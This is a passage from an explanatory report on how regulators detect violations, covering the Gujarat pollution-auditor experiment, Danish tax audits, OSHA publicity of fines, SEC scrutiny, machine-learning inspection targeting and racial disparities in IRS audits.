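Gujarat also relies on private auditors. In 1996 the state's High Court, dissatisfied with the Board's inspections, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the Board.

The court barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and allowed the Board to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors, so a plant could shop around for a lenient one, and an honest auditor risked losing customers. The same conflict of interest would arise if AI developers hired their own auditors.

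Audit prices suggested that many audits were a sham. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The Board considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new rules.

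| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays an agreed price | A central pool pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | Hardly any | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

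The re-checks encouraged auditors to report honestly and let the researchers measure whether they did. Staff from the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the second year, they also made unannounced visits to plants with ordinary audits, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check their work.

Under the ordinary system, 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. Many of these readings were just below it, probably because much lower ones might have looked suspicious. Under the reform, false reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

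Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits, according to independent measurements taken about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions, which makes sense because the Board kept its harshest penalties for them. Duflo and colleagues presume that managers cut pollution because they expected the Board to receive accurate readings, but the experiment did not test this.

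The auditor experiment produced a far better result than doubling the Board's inspections, even though the two experiments ran at the same time and shared many plants. Most of the extra inspections went to plants that had little to fear from one. Honest audits made detection more likely at every plant that submitted a report, including the extreme polluters that the Board had trouble identifying. The comparison is only rough, because the auditor experiment covered a narrower group of plants, chosen for their high pollution potential.

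The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group received the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone re-checks a fifth of the readings. If the fee does not cover the cost of the work, a randomly assigned auditor will still cut corners. Higher pay without re-checks would not stop a plant from offering a bribe. Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but it doesn't come from a randomized comparison.

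The experiment also ran for only two years, and auditors and managers who expected the new rules to last might have found ways around them, for instance by learning which colleges carried out the re-checks. About 30 percent of the plants in the treatment group submitted no audit report in a given year, roughly the same as before, so the reform did nothing about plants that avoided audits altogether.

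IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* reports that Gujarat's regulator later issued new guidelines based on the findings. India's national rules on environmental audits took effect on August 29, 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. They provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, and are meant to supplement the regulators' own monitoring. Random assignment was only one part of the Gujarat reform, and the reasoning of Duflo and colleagues implies that it will do little good unless auditors also earn enough to do the work and expect someone to check it.

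### Audits and letters in Denmark

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, studied an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

The audits found far more evasion on income that taxpayers report themselves than on income that third parties report. An earlier version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* gives rates of 37 percent and 0.3 percent, respectively. Employers report wages to the tax authority and banks report interest, so a taxpayer who enters a false figure contradicts a record the authority already holds. For other income, such as a self-employed builder's earnings from private customers, the authority has only the taxpayer's own report.

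Third parties report 95 percent of all income in Denmark, so overall evasion is low. If the evasion rates for third-party-reported and self-reported income are each shares of that type of income, Danes hide about 2 percent of their total income, and nearly nine tenths of the hidden income is in the self-reported 5 percent. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) summarizes the conclusion that Danes pay their taxes more because they have few opportunities to cheat than because they are reluctant to.

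The same distinction explains where audits have an effect. Matching records will almost certainly expose a false wage figure, so the prospect of an audit adds hardly any risk, and there is little evasion left to deter. But an audit may be the only way to find out whether self-reported income is accurate. Kleven and colleagues found that people who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income the next year, which suggests that the audit had raised their estimate of the chance of getting caught.

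The letters also increased self-reported income, and did so by more when they stated a higher probability of an audit. Believing that an audit might happen was enough to make taxpayers report more, without a visit. This is the clearest evidence from the five experiments that people respond to the inspection probability itself, as Becker's model predicts.

Duflo and colleagues also tested a letter in Gujarat that reminded some plants of their duty to meet pollution limits. The plants received it shortly before the final pollution measurements, and it had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. Managers already knew the rule, whereas the Danish letters told people how likely an audit was. The plants also had much less time and freedom to respond, since a taxpayer can comply by writing a different number on a form but a factory may have to install new equipment.

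## Natural experiments: publicity about violations and losses of staff

OSHA's randomly chosen inspections did not measurably improve safety at neighboring companies, perhaps because those companies never heard about them. In 2009 OSHA began to publicize its largest fines across the country, using a simple cutoff to choose them. Researchers can therefore test whether news of a penalty deters other employers.

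### The $40,000 press release

Matthew Johnson, an economist who also worked on the OSHA lottery studies, analyzed the policy in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). He found that publicizing violations at one workplace led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries.

Before May 2009, OSHA's regional offices decided for themselves when to issue a press release about violations, and some issued almost none. Headquarters then told them to issue one whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in three regions. Only about 1 percent of inspections led to fines that large. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. In April 2009, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and the local paper reported the $73,275 fine the same day.

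An employer that OSHA fines $41,000 is probably much like one it fines $39,000, but the rule called for a press release only about the first. Johnson compared later inspection findings at other workplaces within 5 kilometers of each kind of employer and in the same broad sector, such as manufacturing or construction. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers could not aim to stay below it, and Johnson found no unusual cluster of fines on either side.

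The regional offices often ignored the rule, so a fine above the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points. According to the study's *Online Appendix*, over the next three years inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near employers fined just above the cutoff than near those fined just below it, where the average was 2.3. If the releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or about 1.7 per inspection, a 73 percent drop.

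The 73 percent is rough, since the standard error is consistent with anything from a fifth to all of the violations. The evidence that releases had some effect is stronger. In a 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson tried false cutoffs at other amounts and found no effect at any of them. Before 2009, a fine of $40,000 made a difference only in the two regions that already used that cutoff. The results were similar when Johnson counted only programmed inspections, which matters because a release might change which workplaces attract complaints and inspections.

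The evidence on injuries is weaker. In the draft, workplaces near employers just above the cutoff had about half as many inspections prompted by a death or by the hospitalization of three or more workers as those near employers just below it. But only about a quarter of the employers just above the cutoff received a release because of it. Each release would have had to prevent more accidents than normally happened to explain the whole difference, so chance must have exaggerated the effect.

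### From one release to 210 inspections

Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* reports how Johnson arrived at the number. The calculation uses a radius of 50 kilometers, within which a release reduced violations by an average of 30 percent. OSHA carries out about 311 inspections in the same sector and area in the three years after a release. An earlier study had found that an inspection reduces violations at the same workplace by 48 percent by the time of a later inspection. The equivalent number of inspections is therefore

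311 × 30 ÷ 48 ≈ 194

Rounding probably explains the difference between 194 and 210. Statistical uncertainty matters more, because the standard error of the 30 percent estimate implies a range of about 50 to 340 inspections. The 2017 draft used the 5-kilometer radius, which contains far fewer workplaces, and reported "at least 40" inspections.

The calculation omits any improvement at workplaces that OSHA did not inspect in those three years, so it may understate the value of a press release. It may also overstate that value, because it leaves out the effect of an inspection on the company's other sites. OSHA cannot replace inspections with press releases. If 1 percent of inspections lead to a large enough fine, the agency has to carry out about 100 to have one case to publicize.

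Edwin Foulke, who headed OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release, and he doubted that the effect would last. Johnson's comparison largely answers the first objection, because other influences on safety should be similar just above and just below the cutoff. As for the second, the improvement was still there in the third year. Foulke also pointed out that an employer with many small violations gets no publicity, which is a limitation of the policy.

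### Fear of workers, customers or OSHA

Johnson attributes the effect to managers' fear of how their workers would react. A release reduced violations by about 1.8 per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometers in areas where unions were relatively common, but had no detectable effect where unions were rare. Johnson found the same contrast between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers refuse to pay dues. A worker who reads about a dangerous plant nearby can demand changes more effectively with a union's support, and a nonunion employer may make changes to keep a union out. But heavily unionized areas differ from others in their politics and industries, so unions may not fully explain the difference.

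Customers can react too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavoring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicized its violations.

Managers may also have started to take OSHA itself more seriously. David Michaels, who ran the agency at the time, hoped that the releases would make employers "remember OSHA is on the job", as his former deputy Barab (2017) recounts. Johnson doubts that this was the main reason. If managers had read the releases to learn what inspectors were looking for, they should mostly have corrected the violations that the releases described. Instead, those violations and all others each fell by 0.22 per inspection. But the violations in the releases were less common to begin with, so they fell by 25 percent, compared with 15 percent for the others. The difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that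 managers feared OSHA as well as their workers.

### Local newspapers and the decline of the releases

The policy depended on newspapers to publicize the press releases, and small local papers were more likely than large ones to cover them. At workplaces between 5 and 50 kilometers away, a press release reduced violations by 1.29 per inspection where the main newspaper served few zip codes and by 0.42 where it served many. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) warns that the decline of local news and of unions may have weakened the effect since then.

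*Press and Firms Accountability* (Campa, 2012) found a similar pattern in pollution. Plants 9 miles closer to a newspaper than average released about 29 percent less toxic material than others in the same county and industry. The results were preliminary, and a plant close to a newspaper is probably also close to a town, where more people would notice a smell and complain.

*Worker safety rules are quietly going away* (Torres, 2017) reports that OSHA published about 460 notices of fines a year under President Obama. *Cone of Silence on enforcement news from U.S. Labor Department* (Feldman, 2017) counts 33 enforcement releases in November 2016 and none in the seven weeks after President Trump took office in January 2017. According to JD Supra, the Labor Department later told its agencies not to publicize a case until it was over, except in extraordinary circumstances. Employers had complained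 that the releases treated accusations as proven and stayed online even after OSHA withdrew a citation.

OSHA has resumed publicizing citations before cases are over, but does so much less often than before. Its *News Releases* page lists 25 releases about safety citations from January to August 2026, fewer than a tenth as many per month as under Obama. Every proposed fine in those headlines is above $340,000. Managers are therefore much less likely to read about a fine at a similar workplace nearby than they were during the years Johnson studied.

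### Sister sites and neighbors

The benefits of OSHA's random inspections spread to the same company's other sites, especially nearby ones. In their 2017 report to the Labor Department, Johnson and colleagues estimated that serious injuries fell by 12.5 percent at sites that shared an OSHA area office with the inspected one, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Being in the same industry as the inspected site made no difference. This suggests that the benefits spread mainly because managers paid more attention to safety, not because they learned about a particular hazard.

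The lottery study and the press-release study appear to have opposite results for neighboring companies. Publicity is one likely reason. Most of the random inspections led to small fines that no newspaper reported, while the press-release study is about large fines, many of which newspapers did report. The studies also used different measures, with one counting injuries and the other mainly violations. Shimshack and Ward's study of pollution inspections, which Johnson's draft cites, fits the publicity explanation. Inspections that led to a fine reduced violations across the state, and those without a fine had no detectable effect. Johnson and colleagues add that their lottery results do not cover inspections prompted by a death or a complaint, which neighbors may be more likely to hear about.

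### When the SEC has less capacity

Researchers have measured the effect of weaker SEC scrutiny mostly by looking at the accounts of public companies, not at the investment advisers that SEC examiners visit. Many use *restatements*, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published.

Bonsall, Holzman and Miller (*The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) counted the open investigations at each SEC office when a company restated its accounts. When the backlog was one standard deviation above average, the SEC was 10.4 percent less likely to investigate the restatement. A similar increase in backlog made an investigation 19.4 percent less likely to end in an enforcement action. If both effects apply to the same case, a restatement is about 28 percent less likely to lead to enforcement. Penalties were also lower when the SEC did act.

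Restatements are public, so even a busy office can see them. The backlog therefore made offices less likely to act on problems they could see, much as officials in Gujarat often did nothing about violations they knew of. Busy offices still pursued some of their stated priorities, such as cases in which executives had sold many shares while the accounts were wrong. But they investigated fewer of the cases in which shareholders had lost the most, apparently because those take longer. Bonsall and colleagues also found modest evidence that companies which escaped investigation in busy periods went on to have worse accounts. Backlogs are not random, though, and a region with many open cases may simply have more dishonest companies.

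The government shutdown of late 2018 and early 2019 is a cleaner test, because it reduced the SEC to a fraction of its capacity for reasons unrelated to companies' conduct. *Do Corporate Insiders Respond to Variation in SEC Scrutiny?* reports a study by Bens and three colleagues of how insiders, such as executives and directors, trade their own company's shares. US insiders made significantly higher profits during the shutdown than in the same weeks of the two years before and the two years after. Their profits also rose compared with those of insiders in other countries, including Canada, where regulators had their usual funding. US insiders were also more likely to sell shares ahead of very bad news during the shutdown.

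The SEC sent companies no letters questioning their accounts during the shutdown and no more than usual afterwards, so it did not make up for the lost time. But insiders can sell shares in minutes and choose when to sell, so some may only have brought forward trades they would have made anyway. Firms whose violations take months to plan might not react to a closure of a few weeks.

Blackburne (2014), in *Regulatory Oversight and Financial Reporting Incentives*, studied the SEC offices that review companies' filings, each of which covers particular industries, and measured scrutiny by an office's budget per megabyte of filings. Companies were less likely to publish accounts that they later had to restate when the office reviewing them had a higher budget per megabyte. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure also narrowed the gap between the prices at which investors could buy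 and sell a share by 2.5 to 8.8 percent, a sign that they trusted the company's information more. Budgets are not random either. Blackburne found that offices had less money when the companies they reviewed supported more congressional candidates, and such industries may differ in other ways.

*Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* (Kedia and Rajgopal, 2011) compares misconduct near SEC offices with misconduct farther away, using 331 companies that restated their accounts because of irregularities between 1997 and 2002. Counties more than 100 kilometers from the SEC's headquarters or a regional office were three and a half times as likely to have such a restatement as closer ones. The SEC was also more likely to investigate restatements by nearby companies. Managers far away may have known less about the SEC or correctly judged that its staff preferred not to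 travel. But the offices were in places like New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, whose companies differ from those elsewhere, so the study does not show that opening a new office would reduce misconduct.

The SEC came close to testing this in 2007, when it promoted six district offices to regional status and gave them more money and staff. Weber, Xu and Zhang report in *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that companies in those areas manipulated their earnings less than before, relative to companies elsewhere. These companies also spent less on research and development, so closer scrutiny may have a downside. However, research spending could also have changed because the financial crisis began soon afterward, or because one of the six offices was in San Francisco, near many of the country's technology companies.

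### Larger cuts and unreported harm

Federal OSHA inspections fell by 20 percent in 2025 (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). Stone Update's *Slower Pace Seen in OSHA Inspections* reports that from April to September, inspections fell 21.5 percent from a year earlier and findings of willful violations fell 42 percent. Willful violations per inspection therefore fell by about a quarter. Inspectors may have lacked the time or experience to prove that an employer knowingly broke a rule, or their managers may have become more lenient. These figures do not show whether employers took more risks as a result.

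The SEC studies are weak evidence about very large cuts, because they cover ordinary variation in workload and budgets or a closure that everyone knew would end. In Becker's model, a small staff cut may change very few firms' decisions, while a cut twice as large could make violating worthwhile for many firms at once. Workers and investors may also stop sending in tips if nobody follows them up, which would reduce detection further.

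Some harm never appears in the data. Suppose 100 companies falsify their accounts and half eventually have to restate them. If the SEC then loses staff, 120 companies might falsify their accounts, but only 35 percent might have to restate them. Restatements would fall from 50 to 42 even though fraud rose by a fifth. Similarly, Johnson's study of press releases counts violations that inspectors found and accidents serious enough for OSHA to investigate, but not lung disease that workers develop decades after inhaling dust.

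## Simulations on past data: choosing inspection targets by algorithm

OSHA and the FDA rank workplaces and plants mainly by their past records, while the SEC relies more on its examiners' judgment. Researchers have tested whether agencies would choose inspection targets better with *machine learning*, in which software finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict new ones. Most of these tests are simulations on past data.

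### Predicted harm and preventable harm

A regulator that wants fewer injuries but has time to inspect only one of two workplaces can choose the one where it expects more injuries, or the one where it expects an inspection to prevent more injuries.

| | Foundry | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries expected over five years without an inspection | 40 | 25 |
| Share of them that an inspection would prevent | 5% | 20% |
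| Injuries prevented | 2 | 5 |

An inspector who targets predicted harm goes to the foundry and prevents two injuries, but would prevent five by targeting preventable harm and going to the warehouse. Inspecting the foundry may prevent fewer injuries because the foundry has already fixed every hazard that is cheap to fix, or because its managers ignore inspectors. If an inspection prevented the same share of injuries at both places, the inspector would go to the foundry under either rule.

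Preventable harm is much harder to estimate. A regulator can count the injuries at a workplace it did not inspect, but it cannot observe how many an inspection would have prevented. To estimate that, it has to compare inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones, ideally with a lottery deciding which are inspected.

### The OSHA simulation

OSHA's lottery made such a comparison possible. The agency's lists from 2001 to 2010 contained about 92,000 entries, and it assigned about 28,000 of them to inspection. Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had assigned the same number of inspections to different workplaces on those lists. *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes their main results.

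| Selection rule | Injuries prevented, relative to OSHA's actual program |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 times |

The best rule would have prevented up to 16,000 more injuries over the decade, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), an article by the same three researchers in The Regulatory Review. At their estimate of $53,500 per serious injury, preventing them would be worth about $860 million.

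To get these figures, Johnson and colleagues randomly split the workplaces in the lottery into two halves and trained two models on one half. The first, a Super Learner, combines several prediction methods. It used data from workplaces that OSHA had not assigned to inspection to predict how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection. The second, a causal forest, estimated how much an inspection would reduce injuries at each kind of workplace. It did this by repeatedly sorting workplaces into small groups with similar characteristics and comparing the assigned and unassigned workplaces in each group. Both models used about 30 facts about each workplace, such as its industry, hours worked, past injuries, complaints to OSHA and how promptly it paid its bills.

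The researchers then used the models to rank the workplaces in the other half and identify those each rule would have chosen. The lottery had assigned only some of these workplaces to inspection, so the difference in later injuries between the two groups measured how many injuries the rule would have prevented. They tested on a separate half because a model can fit coincidences in the data it learned from. They repeated the procedure with 250 random splits and took the median result.

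The two machine-learning rules probably performed similarly because injuries and preventable injuries tend to occur in the same places. If an inspection prevents roughly 9 percent of injuries everywhere, the workplaces with the most injuries also have the most to prevent. The causal forest also had a harder task than the Super Learner, whose predictions accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in injuries among uninspected workplaces it had not seen. Nobody can check an individual workplace's predicted benefit this way, and the average benefit is small enough that chance easily obscures differences between workplaces. These results therefore do not show that the two rules would perform similarly in an industry where some firms respond to inspections far more than others.

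Because OSHA could not have trained a model on future injuries, Johnson and colleagues retrained the models on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and tested them on those from 2007 to 2010. The benefits were similar to those from models trained on the whole decade. Across the two versions, each assignment based on predicted injuries would have prevented 0.8 to 1.0 serious injuries a year, and each one based on predicted effects 0.6 to 0.7. The difference between the rules is well within the margin of error. The test may still slightly overstate the benefits, because the models' inputs appear to include injuries from the previous year, while OSHA used figures that were two years old.

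### How much of the gain needs machine learning

A four-year average achieves three quarters of the best algorithm's improvement (0.9 out of 1.2). Conversable Economist explains that a firm with one bad year in twenty can land on OSHA's list even after fixing the problem, while a firm with four bad years probably has a lasting one. An average is also much easier to explain to an employer or a judge than a causal forest.

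OSHA ranked workplaces by injury rate, and some of the gain probably comes from counting injuries instead. A plant with 50 workers and a rate of 14 cases per 100 workers has seven cases a year, while one with 500 workers and a rate of 8 has 40. OSHA's rule puts the small plant first, but a 9 percent reduction prevents almost six times as many cases at the large one. The simulation holds the number of inspections constant, but large plants take longer to inspect, so the gain per hour of inspectors' time is probably less than twofold.

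The estimate has also changed with the method. In a 2017 draft that used a different algorithm, Johnson and colleagues found that OSHA could have prevented 66 percent more injuries. By 2019, they had raised this to "over twice as many" injuries. In all the versions, they found that OSHA could have chosen considerably better from its own lists, but they left out dangerous workplaces that were never on a list.

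### Water permits and restaurants

Federal and state regulators enforce the Clean Water Act at more than 300,000 facilities and inspect fewer than 10 percent of them in a year. Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018) describes a simulation by Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks. They used data from past inspections to predict which facilities would fail an inspection, based on each facility's location, industry and inspection history. In the simulation, they moved inspections to the facilities with the highest risk scores.

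The new allocation caught seven times as many violations as the existing one when there were almost no limits on where inspectors could go, but only twice as many under realistic constraints, such as a separate budget for each state and a minimum chance of inspection for every facility. Even the twofold gain is less certain than OSHA's, because most of the extra violations are predicted ones at facilities that nobody had inspected. The simulation also counts violations found, and the Gujarat experiment showed that finding a violation does not always reduce pollution.

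Researchers have also tried to predict restaurant hygiene violations, in one case from online reviews, and The Regulatory Review lists restaurants among the areas where machine learning can improve inspections. Restaurants suit this approach better than most businesses because many cities inspect all of them regularly, so the training data include both good and bad kitchens. But a health department that has to visit every restaurant can use the predictions only to decide which ones to visit first or more often.

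### A field test at the EPA

The best evidence that a simulated gain can also occur in practice comes from hazardous waste inspections. Researchers at the University of Chicago built a model for the EPA to predict where inspectors would find severe violations. They trained it on data from 2000 to 2013 and tested it on inspections from 2014 (Greenstone 2018, *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting*). The model improved the detection of severe violations by about 50 percent, or 46 percent in a later estimate.

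The EPA's regulators remained unconvinced, according to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab, which developed the model. Their caution was reasonable because the historical data covered only about 2 percent of sites. The researchers therefore arranged a contest in which the EPA and the model each chose half of the sites to inspect.

In the preliminary results, inspectors found severe violations at 22 percent of the sites the EPA chose and 40 percent of those the model chose. The EPA made about 1,190 hazardous waste inspections in fiscal year 2017. Greenstone calculates that, at these rates, using the model would have let the agency find 214 more severe violators, or the same number with 535 fewer inspections. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* gives the gain from the national test as 79 percent, well above the 46 percent forecast. One possible reason is that the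 historical test could only rank sites the EPA had already chosen to inspect, while in the field the model could also pick sites the agency had overlooked.

The contest measured how often inspectors found severe violations, but the EPA may have had other aims too. Its staff may have chosen some sites because a leak there would be especially harmful, even if a violation was unlikely. Still, the agency adopted the model nationwide because of the result.

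The EPA and the states also need enough staff to carry out the inspections. The EPA inspector general found that they fell 20 percent short of their quota for large producers of hazardous waste from 2020 to 2024, as reported by Borst (2026), in *Watchdog*. Inspectors must also be willing to follow the model. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposed randomized trial that would give Clean Air Act inspectors access to risk scores in stages, to test whether inspectors use the scores and whether pollution falls. The researchers expect the model in that trial to almost double the detection rate.

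### Learning only from inspected firms

A model trained on inspection records can miss the same violations as the officials who chose which firms to visit. Suppose inspectors have always suspected scrapyards and never visited laboratories. The records show hundreds of violations at scrapyards and none at laboratories, so a crude model sends inspectors back to the scrapyards, and the violations they find there seem to confirm its predictions. A better model predicts violations per inspection, but its predictions for laboratories are still guesses based on other kinds of business.

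The remedy is to choose some inspections at random. If inspectors visit 100 random laboratories and find violations at 10, the true rate is probably between 5 and 17 percent. A regulator can conclude from this that laboratories deserve attention, but not which ones. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), drew about 2 percent of the tax returns it audited for 2014 from a random sample, which its staff check almost line by line.

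Random inspections find fewer violations than targeted ones, but the loss is modest if only a small share of inspections are random. Suppose a regulator carries out 1,000 inspections a year, and finds violations in 40 percent of those a model selects and 10 percent of those it selects at random. Making a tenth of the inspections random reduces the number of violations found from 400 to 370, but lets the regulator learn whether the model is missing anything. The regulator also needs to retrain the model regularly, since industries and technologies change.

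### Firms that learn the rule

A firm that knows how the regulator chooses its targets can change what the regulator sees, or put less effort into compliance if its score is low. Simulations on past data don't account for these responses. Johnson and colleagues argue that this matters little for OSHA, because the threat of inspection alone had no measurable effect on injuries near the old cut-offs. But those employers did not know they were on a list, and they might react more to a rule that stayed the same for years and that their lawyers had worked out.

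Targeting by preventable harm also gives companies an incentive to ignore inspectors. Inspections appear to prevent no harm at a company that ignores them, so the algorithm will tend not to select it. A regulator could avoid rewarding this behavior by following up known violations separately, with rising penalties, and using the algorithm only to choose new targets.

Hino and her colleagues recommend inspecting some facilities at random, whatever their scores, so that those with low scores still have a reason to comply. This fits the theory of unpredictable inspections, and the random visits can also provide unbiased training data. The IRS keeps the details of its audit selection confidential to prevent gaming, but this makes its choices hard for outsiders to check, as with the SEC's. A regulator can reduce the conflict between preventing gaming and allowing outside checks by publishing its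 general criteria and keeping the exact weights and dates secret.

### Figures that firms report themselves

In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, Adam Finkel, a former OSHA official, argues that targeting inspections by self-reported injury rates sends inspectors to many compliant firms and away from dangerous ones that under-report or whose hazards have not yet hurt anyone. A more sophisticated model that uses the same reports doesn't solve this problem, and may even end up predicting which employers report honestly.

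OSHA's checks during the lottery years found little misreporting, but they mostly compared employers' survey answers with the employers' own injury logs. This comparison would miss any injury that was never logged. Michaels, the former head of OSHA, testified to Congress that a series of studies had found that the logs omitted a substantial portion of the injuries recorded elsewhere.

Regulators can instead use information that the firm does not control, such as workers' compensation claims, hospital records or another agency's findings. Finkel and his colleagues matched OSHA inspections from 2008 and 2009 with EPA records. OSHA's penalties were on average more than five times higher at sites that usually or always broke EPA rules than at sites the EPA had never inspected. Site size may explain part of that gap, because the EPA tends to inspect large industrial plants and OSHA reduces penalties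 for small employers. But penalties were also higher at the persistent violators than at sites the EPA had inspected and found compliant, which suggests that a firm that neglects one set of rules often neglects others.

England's Environment Agency plans to use software to look for anomalies in the waste returns that firms submit, as it moves from routine to risk-based inspections, according to Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026). This may catch careless false returns, but a firm that invents plausible figures will be harder to find without an independent source to compare them with.

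### Disasters too rare to predict

The Mercatus Center, a research center skeptical of OSHA, describes workplace deaths and injuries as combinations of rare events and doubts that regulators can identify hazards that are largely random. OSHA's simulation is evidence against this view for serious injuries, which are common enough at large workplaces for a model to predict well, but the objection is much stronger for disasters.

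Suppose one of 10,000 chemical plants explodes each year. Ten years of records contain only ten explosions, too few for a model to tell real warning signs from coincidences among 30 variables. Even an implausibly good model that flagged 90 percent of the plants about to explode and only 5 percent of the others would flag about 500 plants a year, and fewer than one in 500 of those would explode.

Regulators can instead predict more common problems that lead to disasters, such as severe violations or failed safety valves. The choice matters because a low rate of cuts and sprains is poor evidence that a plant's valves work. Regulators can also give extra weight to the damage a plant could do, as the FDA does for makers of sterile drugs, and inspect the most dangerous plants often even if their records are clean.

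### Race and US tax audits

An algorithm also needs an objective, and a poorly chosen one can shift the burden of enforcement onto one group. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Those ratios imply audit rates of roughly 1.2 to 1.7 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.4 percent for everyone else.

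The IRS does not record taxpayers' race or use it to choose audits. The researchers estimated race from names and neighborhoods, so they give a range. They checked their assumptions against records in which some taxpayers had stated their race.

Much of the disparity comes from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers that depends partly on how many children they have. The IRS audits these claimants more often than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. This explains only part of the disparity, because even among claimants the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. Black claimants did not owe more unpaid tax, and the disparity remained among claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

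The researchers traced much of it to what the IRS was trying to predict. Its main program for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed *refundable credits*, which the government pays out even to people who owe no tax, rather than for the largest total underpayment.

| | Parent | Self-employed builder |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the return | Claims a child who mostly lived with a relative | Hides most of the business's income |
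| Overclaimed credits | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Other unpaid tax | $0 | $10,000 |
| Total underpayment | $3,000 | $12,000 |

A tax agency that ranks people by overclaimed credits would audit a parent who wrongly claims a child before a builder who hides business income, but ranking by total underpayment would put the builder first. Elzayn and colleagues found that returns from Black claimants were more likely to break the rules on claiming children. They also found that the claimants with the largest underpayments often had hidden business income and were disproportionately not Black.

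They then simulated different objectives using nearly 72,000 random audits, which avoided the bias in the IRS's ordinary audit records. An algorithm designed to detect overclaimed credits selected Black claimants at higher rates than others, while one designed to detect total underpayment selected them at lower rates. Targeting total underpayment also uncovered more unpaid tax from the same number of audited claimants.

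The objective explained only part of the disparity. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than even their higher rate of overclaiming would justify, perhaps because the available data on matters such as child custody predict errors less accurately for them. The researchers found suggestive evidence that a different model could reduce the disparity while finding nearly as many overclaimed credits.

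Choosing audits to find the most total underpayment costs more per audit. The average audit of an Earned Income Tax Credit claimant takes only five hours, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, while business income takes longer to check. Cheap audits appeal to an agency short of staff, but they are not always the best use of its money. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes.

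The IRS has also historically used models that predict whether a taxpayer misreported, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). Such a model ranks a taxpayer with an 80 percent chance of a $1,000 error above one with a 20 percent chance of a $50,000 error, although the second taxpayer's expected error is over twelve times as large.

Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) found that design decisions in models for enforcing the Clean Water Act could also create or reduce disparities between groups. For people who live near a polluting plant, however, unfairness usually means too few inspections. An algorithm trained mostly on violations in wealthy areas could direct inspectors away from poor areas, where residents may benefit most from inspections.

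## Inquiries into failures: inspections that missed the problem or led to no action

Better targeting helps only if inspectors then find the violation and their agency acts on it. In four well-documented failures, government staff were already examining the right company: Bernard Madoff's investment business, Boeing, Silicon Valley Bank and the infant formula maker Abbott. Official inquiries later described what the staff saw and why they did not prevent the harm.

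### Madoff's unchecked trades

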